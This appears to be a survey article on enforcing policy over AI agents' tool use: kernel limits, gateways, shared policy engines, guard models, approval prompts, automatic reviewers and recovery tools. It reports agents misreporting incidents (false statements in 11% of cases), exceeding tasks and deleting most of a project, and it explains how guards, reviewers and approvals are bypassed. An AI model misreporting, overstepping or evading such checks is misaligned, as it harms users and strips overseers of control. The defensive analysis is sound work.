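AgentKernel, a proposed system, is a separate trusted layer that controls all access to the model, the tools and stored data. When the agent requests a tool, AgentKernel examines the request, the agent's identity and the source of the relevant data. It then determines which files and network destinations the call needs and, before the tool starts, sets limits in the operating system's kernel that allow access only to those. The same limits apply to any program the tool starts. Afterwards, AgentKernel compares the recorded actions with the agent's stated plan, which could expose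 a false claim to have issued a refund.

When several sets of permissions apply, the agent gets only what they all allow. Suppose the support agent's developer allows it to read invoices, issue refunds and cancel subscriptions, while the company allows only the first two. If the permissions for the current ticket cover only reading invoices, that is all the agent can do. A mistake in one set can't give the agent more than the others permit.

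All this depends on the agent having no other route to the model, tools or data. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that a leftover credential or direct access to files would break the guarantee, and they leave the company to remove both. The forgotten token at PocketOS was such a credential. They also say that AgentKernel can run as an embedded library, which is hard to reconcile with their criticism that Microsoft's toolkit shares a process with the agent. Running AgentKernel in a separate process would be safer.

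AgentKernel is still a design supported by a security argument, and Zou and colleagues have not yet measured its speed or its resistance to attack under realistic conditions. Its kernel limits rely on eBPF, so Mac and Windows would need a different mechanism. Argus and ActPlane provide some evidence that parts of the approach can work, but nobody has shown that the whole design works.

### Counting the paths that each position covers

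Toyoda and colleagues built guardscope to measure how much a control can check from its position. They compared eight designs, including one with no controls, across the 15 paths from a model's decision to its effect. The totals below, from their analysis, count only the paths that a design always covers. Coverage of some other paths depends on how a company sets up its agent.

| Design | Paths checked, of 15 | What the check can inspect |
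|---|---|---|
| No control | 0 | Nothing |
| Gateway for remote tool servers | 1 | The full request |
| The same gateway, with direct network access blocked | 1, plus 1 blocked | The full request |
| Gateway for all tool servers, with direct network access blocked | 3, plus 1 blocked | The full request |
| Harness | 5 | Tool name, arguments and session |
| Harness and gateway | 5 | Tool name, arguments, session and the full request |
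| Policy engine inside the agent's process | 5 | Argument values |
| Kernel | 13 | Files, network destinations and the history of processes |

Five paths bypass every design except the kernel. The figures for the harness also slightly overstate how much it checks, because Toyoda and colleagues count a script as checked even if the harness checked only the command that started it.

A kernel-level control has wide coverage, but it records that a program opened a file without recording which tool call or ticket led to it. It also records activity from programs unrelated to the agent, which adds a lot of noise. These limits may be why most of the products that Toyoda and colleagues classified use designs with narrower coverage. Gateways were the largest group, and ActPlane was the only kernel-level control the researchers found to test.

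To test their analysis, they ran the same 15 actions under each design and compared the control's own records with those of an independent sensor in the kernel. They replayed the actions without a model, so every run was identical. The gateway, Microsoft's toolkit, checked the tool calls that the analysis predicted it would and none of the actions that took other routes. The basic gateway's totals were the same with a different harness.

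ActPlane checked only seven of the 15 actions, though a control in the kernel could check far more. Such a control checks only the kinds of event its developers have connected it to, and most of the actions ActPlane missed were ordinary tool calls. ActPlane also failed to load on two of the Linux kernel versions the researchers tried. A company buying a kernel-level product should therefore ask for coverage measured on its own systems.

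The 15 test actions used only four of the 15 paths, so the totals for the other 11 come from analysis. An action counted as "checked" if it reached a control, even if the control made the wrong decision, so a gateway that approved every refund would score as well as one that enforced the $50 rule.

### Which combinations help

Adding a gateway to a harness gives the company more detail about calls it already checks, but doesn't let it check any more paths. In the tests, the two together covered all seven tool calls and missed the other eight actions. Combining any of the designs below the kernel would still leave the same five paths open.

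Adding a kernel-level control to a harness increases coverage. The harness can check tools that run entirely in the agent's memory, which the kernel can't observe, and the kernel can cover the paths outside the harness. According to the guardscope analysis, the pair could check 14 of the 15 paths, and the last one in some set-ups. In tests, ActPlane checked seven of the eight actions that the harness and gateway had missed, so the three together would have covered 14 of the 15 test actions, although Toyoda and colleagues didn't run them all at once.

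Blocking direct network access also closes a path, and most companies will find it easier than installing a kernel-level control. A gateway can still be worth having because it can resist tampering, which guardscope doesn't measure. An attacker who takes over the harness process can turn off the harness's checks, but not those of a gateway on another machine. If only that gateway holds the billing key, refunds have to pass through it.

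For the support agent, the harness is the natural place to check that a refund is for the customer who wrote the ticket. A kernel-level control on the machine that runs the agent's scripts could stop them from opening other customers' files or contacting unknown hosts. Neither would reliably stop a script from issuing a $500 refund with a stray key. The billing service receives every refund request, whatever its route, and can read the amount. It doesn't have the ticket, but it can enforce a $50 limit on the key.

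## Can one policy mean the same thing on every channel?

The billing service can apply one limit to every refund because every refund ends there. Other rules depend on facts that the final service doesn't have, so a company may write one policy and check it at several enforcement points. Each point sends a description of the proposed action to a policy decision point, the service that uses the policy to decide whether to allow the action. The policy has the same meaning on every channel only if all those descriptions are accurate.

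Suppose the support company keeps its agent's scripts in a repository (a store of code and its history), and a manager asks the agent to give a contractor read access. The agent could fill in the hosting site's invitation form, run a command or send a request to the site's API. The company's policy lets the agent grant contractors read access but never write access.

### One grant, three routes

GitLab, a service that hosts code, offers all three routes. On the screen, the person inviting a member selects a role, and GitLab's *Members of a project* explains that anyone with the Reporter role or higher can copy the code. In the command, documented in *glab repo members add*, the role is optional. If the agent leaves it out, the contractor becomes a Developer, who can change much of the code. The API instead requires an access level, according to GitLab's *Group and project members API*.

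GitHub, a rival service, chose differently for its API. According to its *REST API endpoints for collaborators*, a request that doesn't specify a permission grants write access.

| Route | How the request sets the access level | If the agent leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| GitLab, screen | A choice in the form | Depends on what the form has selected |
| GitLab, command | An optional setting | The contractor can change code |
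| GitLab, API | A required field | The request should fail |
| GitHub, API | An optional field | The contractor can change code |

A policy that searches requests for the word "write" would miss both of the dangerous rows, because neither request contains it.

Spelling out the permission doesn't always help, because GitHub accepts the permission field only for repositories that belong to an organisation. GitHub's *Permission levels for a personal account repository* explains that the owner of a private repository under a personal account can grant only write access. If the scripts are in such a repository, no request can do what the manager asked, and the agent should report that instead of granting write access.

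The result also depends on what access the contractor already has. GitHub uses the same request to add a new collaborator and to change an existing one's permission, and its reply doesn't show that the level changed. A contractor who belongs to a team with write access can still write after the agent grants read access, because GitHub applies the highest role from any source. A contractor new to the repository may get no access until they accept an invitation.

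### Changes between the check and the action

Even a correct description can go out of date before the agent acts on it. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw.

A repository name, for example, can come to refer to a different repository. When someone renames a repository, GitHub redirects the old name to the new one, but GitHub's *Renaming a repository* warns that the redirect stops working if the owner creates a new repository with the old name. Suppose the manager approves access to "support-scripts". Before the agent acts, a colleague renames that repository and uses the old name for a new one that holds exported customer records. The agent's request still matches the approval word for word, but it now gives the contractor access to the customer records. The company can prevent this by recording the repository's numerical identifier with the approval and checking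 that it still matches just before granting access.

Agents that use a screen have a similar problem with web pages, which can change while the model is deciding where to click. In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested ten popular open-source browser agents on artificial and real websites and found that the flaw was widespread. Their remedy monitors the page's structure and layout for changes during planning, then checks the page again just before the agent acts. This reduces the risk of a misplaced click, but it can't detect a change on the server, such as the renaming, unless the page shows it.

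*Mind the Gap* (2025) looked for the same flaw in agents that call tools. Its monitor begins with a list of every ordered pair of tools, and GPT-4o marks the pairs in which one tool checks something that the other then relies on. If the agent starts a marked pair, the monitor can stop it and alert the user, or replace the two calls with a single tool that does both jobs. The researchers combined these measures with prompt changes and tested them on 66 tasks. Rashidi reports that the share of runs with a flaw fell from 12% to 8%.

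A combined tool removes the delay from model processing, but the repository could still change between the tool's check and its request. Only the service that holds the repository can close that gap completely, by checking the current state and making the change in one indivisible step.

### Describing the effect instead of the request

The usual proposal for making one policy work across channels is to translate every request into a canonical effect, a standard description of what the action would change. *Faramesh* (2026) makes this description the policy's only input. It argues that decisions based on an agent's raw output will vary with wording and framework, even when the action is the same.

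*AIRGuard* (2026) uses a description with four parts. For the contractor's access, they might look like this:

| Part | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The kind of action, from a fixed list | Grant access |
| Target | What the action affects | The repository with the agent's scripts |
| Expected effect | The change that people outside the agent could observe | The contractor can read the code |
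| Influencing resource | What most directly led the agent to propose the action | The manager's message |

The last part lets the policy treat the same grant differently if a customer's ticket prompted it. It's also the hardest to fill in reliably, because a model's request doesn't include which text led to it.

The translation has to include defaults. When GitLab's command omits the role, the translation must give the policy a request for the Developer role. Otherwise, the policy's decision will be about an action the agent isn't taking. Someone also has to keep the translation up to date, since GitLab could change the default in a new version.

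### Shaw's test of four enforcement points

Shaw (2026), in *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, measured how consistently one policy works in practice, using a system Shaw built called Oathpost. Oathpost can check an action at any of four points: a library inside the agent's code, a gateway in front of an MCP server, a proxy on the network path, or a hook, which is a program that a coding agent runs before each tool call. All four consult the same policy decision point.

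Shaw prepared 1,540 test cases, 1,360 of them from a generator designed to produce awkward values, and used the library's results as the baseline. Whenever the gateway, proxy or hook could carry a case and get a decision, the decision, the reasons for it and the record of the call all matched the baseline exactly. Each full run included 1,865 of these comparisons.

The test did find one defect. For a rare kind of input, the hook sent no request to the decision point, so the outcome depended on a setting for missing decisions. The policy and the decision point were both correct. Shaw's handwritten cases had passed, and only generated cases exposed the defect.

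The matching results cover less of the policy than you might expect from the total, because an enforcement point can't carry a case if it can't pass on information the case needs, such as the network destination or the person the agent is acting for.

| Enforcement point | Cases compared with the library | Not carried because of the enforcement point | Not carried because of the test set-up | Median delay |
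|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library | Baseline | 0 | 0 | 39.5 ms |
| Hook | 347 | 331 | 857 | 43.9 ms |
| Network proxy | 1,173 | 367 | 0 | 54.7 ms |
| MCP gateway | 345 | 317 | 878 | 91.8 ms |

The hook could not carry 1,188 cases, or 77% of the total. Most of this gap came from the adapters, the test programs that feed cases to each enforcement point. For example, the hook's adapter presented every tool as an MCP tool. A real coding agent also has its own file and web tools, from which the hook can work out a file path or web address. The 77% is therefore a poor estimate of what hooks miss in general, but much of the policy remains untested at the hook.

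The library's perfect coverage calls for similar caution, because Shaw sent the decision point the kind of request the library would send, without running the library's wrappers around real tools. Shaw also notes that the wrappers don't supply a network destination, and more than half of the cases tested rules about destinations. The library might not be able to apply those rules in real use either.

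Missing information can turn a rule off without anyone noticing. If a call reaches Oathpost's decision point with no destination, the policy marks its list of permitted destinations as "not applicable", and the list doesn't block the call. A company could write a careful list, deploy it behind a gateway that never passes on destinations, and get no protection from it. Shaw advises operators to confirm that each rule can take effect at every enforcement point they use. For rules that matter, Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults suggests the stricter approach of refusing any call that lacks the information the rule needs.

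Comparing decisions alone can also miss translation errors. Shaw deliberately removed the arguments from requests in 217 cases. In 97 of them the decision stayed the same, because the policy didn't yet depend on the missing values. The test caught the fault in those cases only by comparing the request the decision point received with the original. A company that compared only decisions might discover such a fault months later, after adding a rule that depends on a missing argument, such as an amount.

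If four enforcement points share a decision point, its errors affect all four. Oathpost tries to catch these errors by applying the policy with two separately written engines and giving no decision if their results differ on which rules an action breaks. Shaw made hundreds of small changes to the engines and the code they share. Of the altered versions that loaded, 66% caused the engines to produce different results on at least one case. Another 25% passed every test, although some of those changes did not affect the software's behavior. An error in shared code can produce the same wrong result in both engines, and Shaw found that catching some of these errors still required tests with expected answers supplied by a person.

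Shaw measured the delays on one laptop, and they include the time taken to record each decision. The broader limitation is that one person built the system, wrote its tests and judged the results, using artificial requests and no real coding agent. Shaw also assumed that all actions pass through an enforcement point; guardscope addresses whether they do. Products from different companies, each with its own decision point, would probably agree less often.

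### A ticket for one route

The missing route is central to *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026). In the paper's opening example, an agent is allowed to grant read access to one repository. The on-screen dialog has a check, but an equivalent command reaches the same stored permissions through code that nobody registered. Even if both routes consult the same policy, the agent might get approval for the dialog and then use that approval on an API with different defaults.

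Their protocol has five steps:

1. **List the routes.** The company starts from the place where a change becomes permanent, such as the store of repository permissions, and works backwards to every form, command, API request, script and MCP tool that can reach it. Software draws these routes as a graph and confirms that every one passes through a checkpoint. It does this by removing the checkpoint and looking for any path that still connects.
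2. **Describe the canonical effect.** Each route has a translator that produces the same ten fields, including who is acting, the operation, the resource and the recipient. The translator fills in defaults at this stage and rejects a request if a field is missing.
3. **Issue a ticket bound to one route.** If the policy allows the effect, the system issues a ticket that records the route, the effect and the current state of the resource. An agent that gets a ticket for the screen and tries to use it for a command loses the ticket and has to apply again for the command.
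4. **Recheck at execution.** The system translates the request again and compares it with the ticket. It also confirms that the permission hasn't expired and that the resource hasn't changed. In the renaming example, the name would now point to a different repository, so the system would refuse.
5. **Require a receipt.** The system reports success only when the service that made the change returns a receipt matching the ticket. If the receipt never arrives, the system reports the outcome as unknown, because the change may have happened.

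The protocol also gives each request an identifier that stays the same across routes, so an agent that retries through another interface can't carry out the same request twice. If the billing service supported this, the refund function that retries after a slow reply could not pay a customer twice.

Zhu and Wang built a reference version with 12 families of effects, such as deleting a document or granting access. Each family has five interfaces (screen, command line, API, script and MCP), which makes 60 routes. They ran 1,732 scenarios through each of two versions of the software that passes requests to the checkpoint, recording 3,464 runs. The system allowed 960 actions, allowed another 192 after the agent obtained a new ticket for a different route, and refused 2,312. Every result matched what they had specified in advance.

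They also estimated how well simpler controls would do on the same scenarios.

| Controls | Scenarios handled correctly, of 1,732 |
|---|---|
| A check on the screen only | 576 (33.3%) |
| One policy applied to canonical effects on every route | 1,440 (83.1%) |
| The full protocol | 1,732 (100%) |

One shared policy therefore handles most scenarios correctly. Of the 292 it got wrong, 96 involved a change of route, 96 involved a change of state after the check, and 100 combined a permitted read with a message to an outsider. The protocol catches these combinations by labelling what the agent reads and keeping the label when the agent switches interface, much as Flowsh does for files. The route changes are less worrying because they all ended in an effect that the policy allowed, so the number of failures that matter in practice is probably smaller than 292.

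These perfect scores mainly show that the software follows its design. Zhu and Wang wrote both the scenarios and the expected answers, and the tests used simulated applications with no language model. They have kept the code and records private, so nobody else can repeat the tests. The 12 tests with lost receipts still usefully illustrate the last step. In each one, the change took place once and the system reported the outcome as unknown, where simpler software might have reported a failure and tried again.

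### Why the proofs cover only declared routes

Zhu and Wang prove that an agent can't get around the policy by switching to another listed interface if nine assumptions hold. The first is that the company's list of routes matches the real system exactly. Software can prove that every listed route passes through the checkpoint, but it can't find routes missing from the list. If an administrator leaves an old, unlisted script on the server that can change permissions, the checkpoint won't guard it, even though the proof is still valid.

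The tests can't settle this either. Zhu and Wang removed routes from the list on purpose, and their software detected every removal because it was set to expect five routes for each family of effects. A company enrolling its own systems has no known total to check against, and could easily miss routes as Son did.

A person can be added to a GitLab project through a form, a command or an API request. They can also gain access by belonging to a group that contains the project, or to another group that someone invites, and a manager can import the members of one project into another. Group membership or an import could give the contractor read access without a request that names both the contractor and the repository. The company is more likely to find these routes by working backwards from the stored permissions, as Zhu and Wang recommend, than by starting from the agent's list of tools.

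The guarantee also relies on accurate translators and on the service at the end of the route, which has to check the current state and make the change in one step, then return a detailed receipt. A company can build this into its own systems but may not be able to get it from an outside service. GitHub's reply to a permission change would be a poor receipt because it doesn't mention the change.

The protocol doesn't cover free-form shell commands because its translators accept only structured requests. Zhu and Wang advise companies to offer a limited set of defined operations or leave the shell out of the protected system. The support agent, for example, could have a defined command for comparing two invoices. A coding agent can't do most of its work with predefined commands, so its company has to control arbitrary commands by other means.

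### When the wording changes the verdict

One option is a guard, a language model that judges each action before it runs. Developers usually test guards on structured tool calls, but a coding agent may do most of its work through commands and scripts. *TOOLROSETTA* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) tested whether a guard's verdict stays the same when only the form of the action changes.

They took recorded actions from AgentDojo and from AgentHarm, a collection of harmful requests to agents, and used a program to rewrite each one as Python code and as a shell command. The program then converted each rewritten action back and compared it with the original, which ensured that the tool and its arguments matched. The user's request and the earlier conversation also stayed the same. The table shows each guard's false alarm rate on AgentDojo, which is the share of harmless actions it would block.

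| Guard | False alarms, structured call | Increase when written as a shell command |
|---|---|---|
| Safiron | 16% | 47.1 points |
| AgentDoG | 63% | 29.8 points |
| ShieldAgent | 40% | 26.8 points |
| TS-Guard | 8% | 21.2 points |
| StepGuard | 4% | 0.3 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (general model) | 8% | 2.5 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (general model) | 1% | 0 points |

The false-alarm rates of four of the five specialised guards rose by 21 to 47 percentage points. TS-Guard is the clearest case because it did well on structured calls but blocked 29% of the same harmless actions when they were written as shell commands. It also caught somewhat more of the unsafe actions, but it became worse overall at telling harmless actions from unsafe ones. Safiron, AgentDoG and ShieldAgent normally judge whole plans or sequences of actions and were already weak on this test, so their results are better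 evidence of instability than of how they perform in their usual role.

A comparison of five guards is too small to show why StepGuard held steady. Its developers trained it on different actions in the same context, which may have taught it to look past the form of the request, but Demirkiran and Ernstberger don't claim to know the reason.

Their remedy is a small-scale version of the canonical effect. A parser of about forty lines turns the command back into a structured call before the guard reads it, which removes the difference completely. This was bound to work because each command contained a single call in a style the parser knew, but a real script with loops, variables and calls to other programs has no simple structured form to restore.

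The guards' decisions also depended on the agent's explanation of its action. When the researchers removed the explanation and left the action unchanged, AgentDoG's false alarms on AgentDojo rose by 11.9 points, while Claude's fell by 3.2, partly because the explanations in that benchmark often repeated an attacker's instruction. The harness has the agent's explanation, but a gateway usually receives only the call, so the same guard could allow an action in one place and block it in the other. A company should test its guard where it will run, on actions in the form its agent actually writes.

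## What limits the damage when a check or an approval fails?

Even a guard that a company has tested where it runs will let some harmful actions through. The usual backstop is a person who reads a description of the action and approves or refuses it, but people miss harmful actions too. So the company also needs ways to undo an action, and records good enough to show that it happened.

### How carefully people read approval prompts

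Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those commands are probably routine, so the approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness. The same post describes a better test, in which 1,053 paid testers did a coding session with one prompt replaced by a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the time early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They may have been less careful because they weren't working on their own projects, but that doesn't explain why they refused less often as the session went on.

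A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that turns off approval prompts, and 62% of users have either used that mode or turned off prompts for a shell command.

Users seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Some of those rejections are presumably about quality rather than safety, but a support manager might still do better reviewing one list of the day's proposed refunds than answering forty separate prompts.

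### Automatic reviewers

Anthropic and OpenAI now offer a second model that reviews actions in place of a person. Claude Code's version, auto mode, is the default starting mode in the terminal and VS Code, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Codex's version reviews only requests that go beyond the sandbox or that a person would otherwise have to approve. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its use at OpenAI with 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720.

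The makers have published these results for harmful actions:

| Reviewer | Harmful actions in the test | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, March 2026 | 52 real cases of an agent exceeding its task | 17% |
| Claude Code, March 2026 | 1,000 artificial data leaks | 5.7% |
| Codex, April 2026 | Artificial cases of an agent exceeding its task | 9.7% |
| Codex, April 2026 | Artificial prompt injections | 0.7% |
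| Claude Code, August 2026 | The dangerous commands shown to the paid testers | 11% |
| Claude Code, August 2026 | Attacks by Apollo Research, after Anthropic had strengthened the classifier | 7% |

The tests differ too much to rank the two products. False alarms were rare in both. In March, Claude Code's classifier blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions, and Codex's reviewer refused 0.9% of the requests that users had approved.

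Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* shows that reducing false alarms can mean missing more dangers. A fast filter flags suspicious actions, and a reasoning step then decides whether to block them. The filter alone missed 6.6% of the 52 real cases but blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding the reasoning step removed most false alarms but raised the misses to 17%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. With the support agent, a manager's request to "sort out" a double charge might pass as consent to cancel the subscription.

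The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not tool results or the agent's explanations. This protects it from hostile text in web pages and from persuasive arguments by the agent. However, if a company passes customers' tickets to the agent as user messages, the classifier may treat a customer's request as the company's own.

BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an independent trial with much less favourable results. Auto mode, running with Sonnet 4.6, missed 81.0% of the actions it should have stopped and blocked 19.8% of the others. Some of the missed actions never reached the classifier, because auto mode lets an agent edit project files without review, but the miss rate was still 70.3% among the kinds of action that do reach it. The trial covered only 253 actions, and varied how much harm an action could do and how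 widely the harm would spread. It also came before Anthropic strengthened the classifier, so the current miss rate is probably lower, though it may still be well above 17% when the user's instructions are vague.

Anthropic also commissioned a test of 72 prompt injection scenarios, ten runs each, and reports that none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence that the classifier helps, since only 0.09% of attacks succeeded without it. The Codex results are more informative because, with GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% of attacks succeeded when Codex had full access and 5.83% when it had both its sandbox and the reviewer.

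Trębacz and colleagues warn that their reviewer does not guarantee security, and report that testers misled it into approving some commands. A company can keep firm rules alongside a classifier. In Claude Code, a rule that forbids a tool applies in every mode, and a rule that requires a person's approval still applies in auto mode. The support company could therefore let the classifier handle routine commands and still require a manager to approve every call to the refund tool.

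### Whether the approved action is the one that runs

Someone approving an action can judge only what the prompt shows. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of agents misusing files across 13 harnesses. In 31 of them, the approval prompt gave the user too little information because it showed a command but not its effects on files.

The agent may also write the description the user sees, so an agent that an attacker controls can describe a harmful command as harmless. *What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) proposes a property called consent integrity to prevent this. It requires a trusted program outside the agent to build the description from the real action and show it where the agent can't alter it or answer for the user. The approval then covers only that exact action. Weng's prototype fingerprints the action at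 approval and compares the fingerprint with the action about to run. It refused all three swapped actions in Weng's test.

Producing an accurate description is harder. When the prototype can't work out what a command does, it labels the command "uninspectable" and asks the user, unless the command uses only tools on a trusted list. Weng tested it on two public collections of commands:

| Collection | Commands | Result |
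|---|---|---|
| Known misuses of ordinary tools | 1,330 | 10.0% passed without a warning |
| Examples of normal use | 28,798 | 87.0% labelled uninspectable |

Every misuse that passed went through a tool on the trusted list. Removing tools from the list would catch more misuse but produce more prompts, and people already approve most prompts. According to Weng, such a program can't avoid this trade-off by examining commands alone. The prototype also lacks the protected display and the software that would force every action through it, so consent integrity remains mostly a design.

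A command that exactly matches an approval can still do something the user did not approve. In *Approval Laundering*, Wang (2026) set up a project whose configuration added every changed file to each commit. The user had approved a specific commit command, but in 9 of 20 runs it also committed an edit that the approval did not cover. Wang then built a token that ties an approval to details such as the agent, session, tool and arguments. The token stopped another agent or a later session from reusing an approval, but it did not significantly change how often the unapproved edit was committed, because the command matched the approval word for word.

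A person's approval can also go out of date before the agent acts, which *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* calls stale consent. A manager might approve refunds for "everyone charged twice in March" when three customers match, but forty might match by the time the agent acts. The proposed remedy includes a dry run, so that the person approves the effect. The manager would approve three named customers and three amounts, which would be rechecked just before execution.

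The prompt also has to account for earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) recommends showing the user's original restriction in its exact words, the real tool and recipient, and the combined effect of the pending action and the steps before it. It also recommends linking each claim to its evidence and showing any gaps. For example, a manager has little reason to refuse a prompt that reads "Send reply to customer 104", but would have a reason if it read "This reply gives customer 104 a phone number from customer 102's record".

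### When no decision arrives

A check can also fail by giving no answer, because the policy service is down or nobody is available to approve. A system that fails closed refuses the action, and one that fails open allows it.

Failing open keeps the support agent working during an outage, but it removes the check even though the policy hasn't changed. An attacker who can overload the policy service can then bypass the $50 refund limit. Failing closed prevents this, but even a short fault stops every refund. It may also leave a job half finished, with a subscription cancelled but its refund blocked.

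People may respond to interruptions by turning off the protection that causes them. Zhong and colleagues describe a Cursor user who turned off delete protection so the agent could remove duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project.

Claude Code has a mode for unattended scripts that refuses almost any action that would normally need approval. In auto mode, it asks a person after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, or ends the run if nobody is available. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex distinguishes a timeout from a refusal and tells the agent that a timeout doesn't prove the action is unsafe. That helps the agent choose its next step, but a timeout is no reason to let the action run.

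The support company can choose separately for each action whether to allow it when a check is unavailable. Drafting a reply can continue during an outage, because nobody outside the company receives the draft. Refunds and outgoing messages should wait in a queue. Letting the agent read customer records without the check is riskier than it looks, because the data stays in the agent's context and may end up in a later message.

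### Staged files and snapshots

Recovery matters most when the other controls have failed. Of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, 207 described actual harm or a demonstrated attack. Where the report showed whether the user could recover, 40% of cases involved permanent loss, 31% were easy to repair and 29% took substantial effort. People are more likely to report dramatic losses, so the share of permanent losses is probably lower for everyday mistakes.

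The agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of the cases where its reaction was known, and made false statements about the event in another 11%.

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a Linux filesystem that keeps an agent's changes apart from the user's files until the user accepts them. Suppose the support agent runs a script that compares invoices and then tidies the folder. When the script changes a file, YoloFS writes the new version to a separate store and leaves the original alone. The agent sees the changed version, so its later commands work normally. At the end, the user reviews the differences and either commits or discards them, and the agent can't commit its own changes.

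YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and lists what the command changed. If the tidying script deleted an invoice, the agent can notice the deletion, return to the previous snapshot and try again. Restoring a snapshot can't undo a read, so when a program tries to open a sensitive file, YoloFS can pause the program and ask the user first.

Git gives weaker protection because it doesn't track files outside the project or files the user has told it to ignore, and it normally keeps its history in a folder the agent can delete. Of the reports with demonstrated harm, 42% involved something outside the project.

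Agents using YoloFS detected and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects. In the other three, the agent mistook the harmful changes for part of the job, but YoloFS still held them for the user to reject. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time, the same as without YoloFS, and interrupted users less. However, the user still has to approve the final changes, and may accept a long list without reading it.

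Snapshots are practical only if they are quick. Rashidi describes DeltaBox, a sandbox that can save or restore an agent's state in under ten milliseconds because it saves only what has changed since the previous one. At that speed, a harness could take a snapshot before every command.

### Databases, outside services and disclosed data

Restoring a snapshot of the agent's machine doesn't reverse changes the agent made on other computers. For a database, the company can hold changes in a transaction and roll them back if they look wrong, within the limits described earlier. Once the changes are committed, the company needs a backup to recover the earlier data.

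The agent's credentials must not be able to delete that backup, as they could at PocketOS. The backup therefore belongs in a separate account whose key no agent or script can find. Restoring a backup also erases legitimate changes made since it was taken, so after a small mistake it may be better to copy back only the damaged rows.

Most outside services can't cancel a completed request, so the company has to offset it with a new one, called a compensating action, such as charging a customer again after a mistaken refund. This action can also go wrong, for example if the agent charges the wrong card, so it needs its own approval rather than running automatically.

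| What the agent did | What the company can do | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Overwrote an invoice file | Discard the staged change or restore a snapshot | Any decision someone based on the wrong file |
| Deleted customer records | Cancel the transaction or restore a backup | Changes made after the backup |
| Refunded the wrong customer | Charge the customer again or ask for the money back | The loss, if the customer can't or won't pay |
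| Exposed the billing key | Revoke the key | Whatever someone has already done with it |
| Sent one customer's phone number to another | Warn the affected customer | The disclosure |

The disclosure in the last row has no real remedy, because nobody can make the recipient forget the number. Controls that prevent disclosure, such as narrow database roles and data labels, therefore deserve more effort than the company's ability to restore files might suggest.

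### Checking the result of an approved action

An approved action can report success and still cause a change that nobody approved. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that marks an invoice as paid. A database trigger, a rule that runs automatically after certain changes, also creates a notification. A check on the agent's request would miss the notification because the request doesn't mention it.

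The EffectMatch system compares a command's lasting changes with the approved ones. The company's application first states which changes it expects. EffectMatch ties that approval to the current data and to a single attempt, and refuses to start if it finds a route to lasting changes that it can neither observe nor block. It runs the command in an open transaction, records every change, including those made by triggers, and compares them with the expected list. If the lists match, it commits the transaction. In the invoice example, it finds the extra notification and cancels both changes.

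Outside services usually can't keep a change pending while it is inspected. When they can't, EffectMatch restricts the request beforehand and checks the available evidence afterwards. If the result is wrong or unclear, EffectMatch blocks any later step that depends on that result, but it can't undo the effect. Like Zhu and Wang's protocol, it treats the outcome as unknown if the reply is lost, and it won't retry automatically.

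Zhang and colleagues compared EffectMatch with a common method that cancels changes only when a tool reports an error. They ran both on 12 business tasks and introduced faults such as missing updates and altered values. In 117 runs, the fault produced a wrong result. EffectMatch rejected all 117 results, while the common method accepted them all. Both completed every fault-free run. On a larger set of 206 tasks, the common method also discarded 21 correct results because a tool had reported an error, even though the agent then recovered from it.

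These scores depend on knowing the right answer in advance. The researchers took it from earlier correct runs for the 206 tasks, and worked it out from the request and the business rules for the 12. A company can work out the answer for a refund, where the expected change is one payment to one customer, but would find this much harder for a request to improve some code. On PostgreSQL, EffectMatch also locks the tables it monitors until it has finished, which could make other programs wait. If the approval is wrong, a mistaken refund will still match it.

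### What an audit record needs

An investigator reconstructing an event that crossed several channels has to connect records from different systems. The simplest way is to give each attempted action its own identifier and pass that identifier from the harness to the policy service, and then to the service that makes the change. Matching records by time alone fails when the agent handles several tickets at once.

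The records should show whose login began the task, which data the agent had read, the exact action it proposed, the policy's decision and version, the text that any human approver saw, the credential used, and the change actually made. Zhang and colleagues insist that the agent not supply the approved result or the evidence of the actual one, because it would then be vouching for itself. The agent shouldn't be able to edit the log for the same reason. Storing labels or fingerprints in place of customers' details keeps the log from becoming another source of leaks.

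Suppose the billing company's statement lists two refunds for the same afternoon.

| Record | $40 refund | $500 refund |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | Customer 104's ticket and the agent's request | None |
| Policy service | Allowed | None |
| Billing service | Paid, with the support agent's key | Paid, with the support agent's key |

The records for the $40 refund are complete. The $500 refund has no recorded request or decision, although the money has gone. A script may have called the billing service directly, someone may have copied the key, or the logging may have failed. Each possibility is serious enough to investigate, but a company that searched its own logs only for refused requests would find nothing wrong. It has to start from the billing company's list of refunds and look for any that its own records can't explain.

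An approved request can also have no record of its result. Before a dependent step runs, EffectMatch checks for a saved record that the earlier action finished exactly as approved. If there is none, the step waits until the outcome is settled. For the $500 refund, the support company should revoke the key before it investigates, because whoever or whatever used the key may use it again.

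## Which published frameworks try to cover every channel?

Revoking the key stops the unexplained refunds, but the support company still needs controls that would have caught the first refund. It can draw on several published frameworks. The most ambitious is Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM), a specification for software that checks an agent's actions before they take effect. Two security organisations, OWASP and MITRE, publish catalogues of risks and attacks, and national cybersecurity agencies advise companies on adopting agents.

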